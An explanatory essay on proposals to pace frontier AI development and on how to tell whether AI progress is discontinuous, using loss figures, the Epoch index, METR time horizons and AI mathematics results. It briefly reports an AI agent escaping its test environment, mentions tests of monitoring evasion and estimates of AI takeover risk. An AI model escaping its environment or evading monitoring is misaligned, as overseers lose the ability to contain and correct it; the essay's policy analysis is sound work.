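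Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, similar to what bank supervisors sometimes have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

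In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A limit on progress could protect its lead, and investors would expect it to keep growing. Collingridge's dilemma applies to the developers themselves, since the more they earn from AI, the more it costs them to hold it back. Outside evaluators would help only if they could report what a company would prefer to hide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should also see how much AI research AI systems do, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

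On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their main reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding, as Faisal quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). Like the worry about gradual disempowerment, this concern does not depend on the AI being hostile.

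They want shared rules because without them a cautious company falls behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and says the pause carried "a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty.

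### How to measure a limit

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability it gave to the actual i-th token. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

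Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other training methods only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict huge amounts of text. If so, perplexity measures the source of progress more directly than a collection of tests does. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they would help its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table shows some of the figures for OpenAI's models from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*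 (Faisal, 2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It could also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would combine loss data with a test of the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

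The AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch a trick this crude but might miss subtler ones.

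The other problem is that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit prevented companies from using them. If a limit held capabilities still for a year and a company then used everything it had learned, a year's progress could arrive at once. That would not count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure, but a government would still have to deal with it all at the same time. Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, because the delay is valuable and governments might lift the limit gradually, but they would also restrict the research.

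### The case for a pause

Amodei added a more specific proposal in November. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but calculates that it would delay progress only slightly. In the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if every improvement from January 2027 had to undergo the wait. A 14-day wait would postpone automation by about two weeks, and the six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These are median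 results from a model with wide uncertainty, and the group's previous model had fitted the recent acceleration badly. They still support the view that delaying one stage of development postpones automation much less than slowing the research as a whole.

The AI Futures Project therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Its best reason is that nobody is likely to learn within a year or two how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down. A pause would allow time for negotiations and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

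Amodei's strongest reason for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. A pause would also delay treatments for diseases that kill people now. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The two sides disagree most about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two is enough, Amodei's slower pace could provide that time without giving up the American lead. If the work takes ten years, even a well-designed waiting period would leave most of it undone, and the choice would be between an agreement with China and building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Christiano estimates that the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%, which would make it dangerous to wait and see which side is right.

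## What evidence would show that AI progress is discontinuous

Whether to pause AI depends partly on whether its progress is still gradual, and the evidence from late 2026 seems mixed. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index that was at most a few months ahead of trend. In mathematics, a greater number of famous problems were solved in six months than in the previous 34 years. AI models of the same generation produced both results, so people can call AI progress smooth or explosive depending on which result they cite.

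### Four observations that look alike

People use "discontinuity" to mean at least four different things. The table shows how each would look on an index that normally rises by 14 points a year.

| Observation | Example | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | One model gains an extra 14 points, then the record goes back to rising by 14 a year | A steady trend before the jump and at least a year of records after it |
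| Change of rate | The record starts rising by 28 points a year, with no single model far ahead | Several successive records, preferably from more than one developer |
| Jump on one task | Scores on a chemistry test go from 10% to 80% while the index rises as usual | Scores on each test as well as the average |
| Jump that only the public sees | A company improves its models steadily, releases nothing for a year, then releases one that is 14 points better | Dates and scores of the models it did not release |

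A sudden jump in AI capability and a temporary speedup can lead to the same level of capability. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, considers a case in which the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years, then goes back to doubling every 7. The horizon would double almost seven times in those two years instead of about three and a half, and would end up about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or two years ahead. A single model that arrived two years early would have the same effect, but a temporary speedup gives people several intermediate models to learn from.

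Outsiders find it especially hard to tell a jump in what AI can do from a jump in what companies publish. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, which it called its "next major model". The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) that the hundreds of solutions OpenAI published in October also came from an unreleased model. A graph of solutions by publication date would show a sudden jump on 6 October even if the model had found them steadily over several weeks.

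Models that anyone can use sometimes have abilities that nobody has tried. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a research topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced some of this work, had by then been publicly available for nearly two months.

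Higher spending can also make progress look discontinuous. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes proof. To find out how much of a new result comes from a better model, researchers would have to give older models the same problem, number of agents and budget.

### A few months ahead on the index

Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, according to its newsletter of 11 November 2026. The record score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. AI Impacts measured jumps in ships and explosives in years of progress at the previous rate. By that measure, the 5-point gain between the two models is 5/14 of a year, or 4.3 months, and subtracting the time between their releases gives the size of the jump ahead of the trend.

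Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the date of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI still described Astra as its next model on 1 August, so the two releases were at most 100 days (3.3 months) apart. Fable 5.2 was therefore between one and four months ahead of trend.

Even that lead is uncertain, because an error of two points in either score would change it by about seven weeks. Epoch AI reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. When two developers reach the same level within weeks of each other, one is less likely to have made a breakthrough the other lacks.

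### More than thirty years ahead in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The old rate was therefore less than 32 in 34 years, or under one a year. At that rate, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years. Subtracting the half-year that actually passed leaves mathematics more than 33 years ahead of trend.

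The average may be too low a baseline, because the best year before 2026 had four solutions. But even at four a year, 32 solutions would have taken eight years, and mathematics would still be seven and a half years ahead.

Some narrower measures jumped further. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain points of a function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. By 1974 mathematicians had proved that at least a third of them do, and by 2020 they had raised that to about 42%, a gain of less than a fifth of a percentage point a year. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to more than 66%, as Gusev and Bernal Neira describe. This was over a century ahead of trend and would rank among AI Impacts' ten largest jumps. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis, which took the figure to its maximum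 of 100%.

Counts of solved problems can misrepresent the pace of progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these problems years before the site was updated. Anyone who used the update dates as a baseline would overestimate how fast mathematics had been progressing before the jump.

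A count also depends on what qualifies as a solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 problems. OpenAI said its model had fully solved 63% of them, about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Partial solutions and corrections are far from enough to explain a thirty-year lead, but they could easily change a month-to-month comparison.

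The supply of good problems is limited too. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a particular distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach nobody anything. At the recent pace, the 68 unsolved problems on djbinder's list would run out in about 13 months, and the rate of solutions would then fall to zero however capable AI had become.

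### Why the two measures disagree

The two calculations use different baselines. The index compares new AI models with AI progress since 2024, which was already fast, while the count of mathematical problems compares the models with what people achieved over three decades. Similarly, aircraft got faster over 16 years, but those gains showed up in the Atlantic crossing record all at once, in 1919.

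A count of solved problems can also jump when ability rises smoothly. Suppose the difficulty of 4,000 open math problems follows a bell curve, and AI solves every problem below its own level. If AI rises from three standard deviations below the average difficulty to two, the number it can solve goes from about 5 to 91. Another step of the same size raises it to about 635. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 in the October release are 9% of them. If the difficulty of real problems is distributed roughly like this, each further step in ability would now bring hundreds of solutions.

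The index also averages many skills. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In November METR published results on tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that METR staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

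Epoch AI found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The formula behind the index can also help researchers find jumps on single tests, by comparing a model's predicted score with its actual one. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involved images. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code. If a model scored far above its prediction on one test while the index stayed on trend, that would indicate a jump on one task.

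There is no sign of a large discontinuity in average AI ability, but there was one in mathematics. A smooth average could hide a jump in one field that matters to the people who work in it. A hospital's security staff, for example, need to know whether AI has suddenly improved at breaking into computers.

### Why ten years is the wrong threshold for AI

AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off suited trends that went back centuries, but the current trend on the Epoch index is only about two years old. A trend that short can't be extrapolated ten years with any confidence, so nobody can say whether a model is ten years ahead of it.

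The threshold would also be almost impossible to reach. A single model would have to gain 140 points on the index, which is ten years of progress and more than three times the entire 44-point rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to Claude Fable 5.2. For time horizons, ten years of doubling every 7 months is a 145,000-fold increase. If the trend were at five hours, a model ten years ahead of it would complete tasks that take a person about 360 working years. Passing a test that counts any smaller jump as "continuous" is very weak evidence that progress is gradual.

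A better threshold would depend on how quickly people can respond. Anthropic, for example, promises a risk report every three to six months, so a model six months ahead of trend could bring as much progress as the company normally expects between two reports. The index record of November 2026 is below that threshold, while the mathematical results exceed it many times over.

### Whether the rate has changed since 2024

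There is stronger evidence that the rate of AI progress has changed than that capabilities have jumped in level. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which could complete tasks that take people about two seconds. GPT-4 reached about five minutes in 2023, Claude Opus 4.5 about five hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with no clear acceleration. When METR left out its shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of that rate. Ten months later, with more tasks and newer models, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

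The Epoch index shows a similar change at about the same time. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

With moderate noise in simulated data, their method could detect a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but detection took about four times as long with high noise as with low noise. The share of false alarms ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. An alarm is a good reason to look further, but it isn't enough to settle the question. The index and the time horizons don't provide independent confirmation either, because they cover many of the same models.

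Part of the apparent acceleration could come from METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Steadily improving AI would therefore move through that range quickly, and growth in its time horizon would appear to speed up. But the best models passed that range around the end of 2024, and difficulty rises steadily again above it, so this does not explain the rapid growth since then.

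Another possible bias would have the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, they probably finished faster than typical professionals would have, so METR would have underestimated how long those tasks take. Time horizons would then have grown faster than its figures suggest.

Progress looks less dramatic when measured by the horizon at 80% success. METR originally found that this horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and grew at a similar rate. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the two had since diverged. The 80% horizon seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly until OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, and then return to its earlier slope, which would be closer to a jump in level than to a lasting change of rate. Figures in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare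 and colleagues, 2026) fit this reading. It reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The old seven-month doubling time would also give a roughly threefold rise in a year.

The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had recently begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning and could not keep increasing its share of their budgets so quickly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 counts against that prediction so far, but it covers only one company.

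A single model's result cannot show whether AI progress is discontinuous, because the measurements are too imprecise. If time horizons double every 131 days, AI would take almost 16 months to get from the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to the top. METR's tasks would not show whether a model was six months ahead of the trend or six months behind it.

Whether a new model looks like a jump also depends on what it is compared with, as Claude Mythos shows. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the index, which would put it four months ahead of trend. But when outsiders converted the same scores to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos was about on trend for the field as a whole. Anthropic had previously been behind on the index, so some of its jump may have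 been catching up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as the previous model. Todd took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model and could not repeat the gain every two months.

AI progress in programming and mathematics has probably been faster since 2024 than before. It is much less certain whether progress across the field is still speeding up.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

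Researchers had already argued about sudden jumps on single tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing but large ones did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. The paper called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

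Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps in ability often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and a model gets a mark only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, its average score is p¹⁰. As p rises in equal steps from 50% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. With a mark for each correct digit, the same models would show steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

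All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden jumps in the graphs, but it is sometimes the right way to score. A program that breaks into a bank in ten steps is useless to a thief if one step fails, so its success rate could rise from almost nothing to a third while its reliability at each step improved only gradually. Some jumps also remained under smoother scoring. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain point, even when the scoring was continuous.

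The dispute provides little evidence about jumps over time, because it was about differences between models of different sizes. Two sizes of the same model may come out on the same day, so a sharp difference between them can't be converted into years of progress. But the dispute showed that people tracking a dangerous ability should measure success on the individual steps of a task as well as on the whole task, since the steps may give earlier warning.

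By 2026 the question had become less central. Bengio and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can answer expert science questions and still miscount the objects in a picture. Such uneven abilities could still produce surprises on single tasks, whichever side was right about the 2022 graphs. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

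### Tests to fix in advance

A test is most useful if people agree on its threshold before they know the result. Makrehchi proposed five tests similar to those in the table below, but without numerical thresholds. The thresholds in the table are judgements, mostly based on the six-month standard. Six months of progress is 7 points on the Epoch index, or a 2.6-fold increase in time horizon if the trend is one doubling every 131 days. Results between the stated limits would leave a test unresolved.

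Mathematics has already jumped far ahead of its old trend, so the test there is instead whether the faster rate lasts. Using a fixed list of problems prevents people from choosing the ones AI happened to solve. Besides djbinder's list, they could use the 6 October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which AI models ranked by importance. Epoch AI also keeps a set of unsolved problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution, so nobody has to wait for referees. A low count of solved problems would be harder to interpret than a high one, because the problems that remain may be the hardest.

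No single failed test should be decisive, because if each of six independent tests had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 47%.

| Metric | Trend | Threshold | For continuity | Against continuity | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New records on the Epoch index | 14 points a year | 7 points ahead of trend | No record passes it by the end of 2027 | A record passes it and stays there as more test results come in | Epoch AI, publicly |
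| Gain on the Epoch index from November 2026 to November 2027 | 14 points | 28 points | 21 points or less | 28 or more, with at least two developers gaining over 21 (change of rate) | Epoch AI, publicly |
| Time horizon at 50% success | Doubles every 131 days | 2.6 times the trend | Whole confidence interval below it for each new leading model | Whole confidence interval above it for any model | METR, publicly, but it skips some releases |
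| Solutions to the 68 problems left on djbinder's list, December 2026 to May 2027 | Under one a year before 2026 | 16 | 2 or fewer (the burst is over) | 16 or more (a lasting change of rate) | Anyone who can check published proofs |
| Share of AI-designed tests that METR's staff find useful | None in November 2026 | Half | The share rises over several generations of models | It goes from under 10% to over half in one generation | METR |
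| Successive internal models at one developer, scored on the Epoch index | 14 points a year | 7 points ahead of trend | No internal step passes it, even if a public release does | An internal step passes it | Developers, and outside evaluators they admit |
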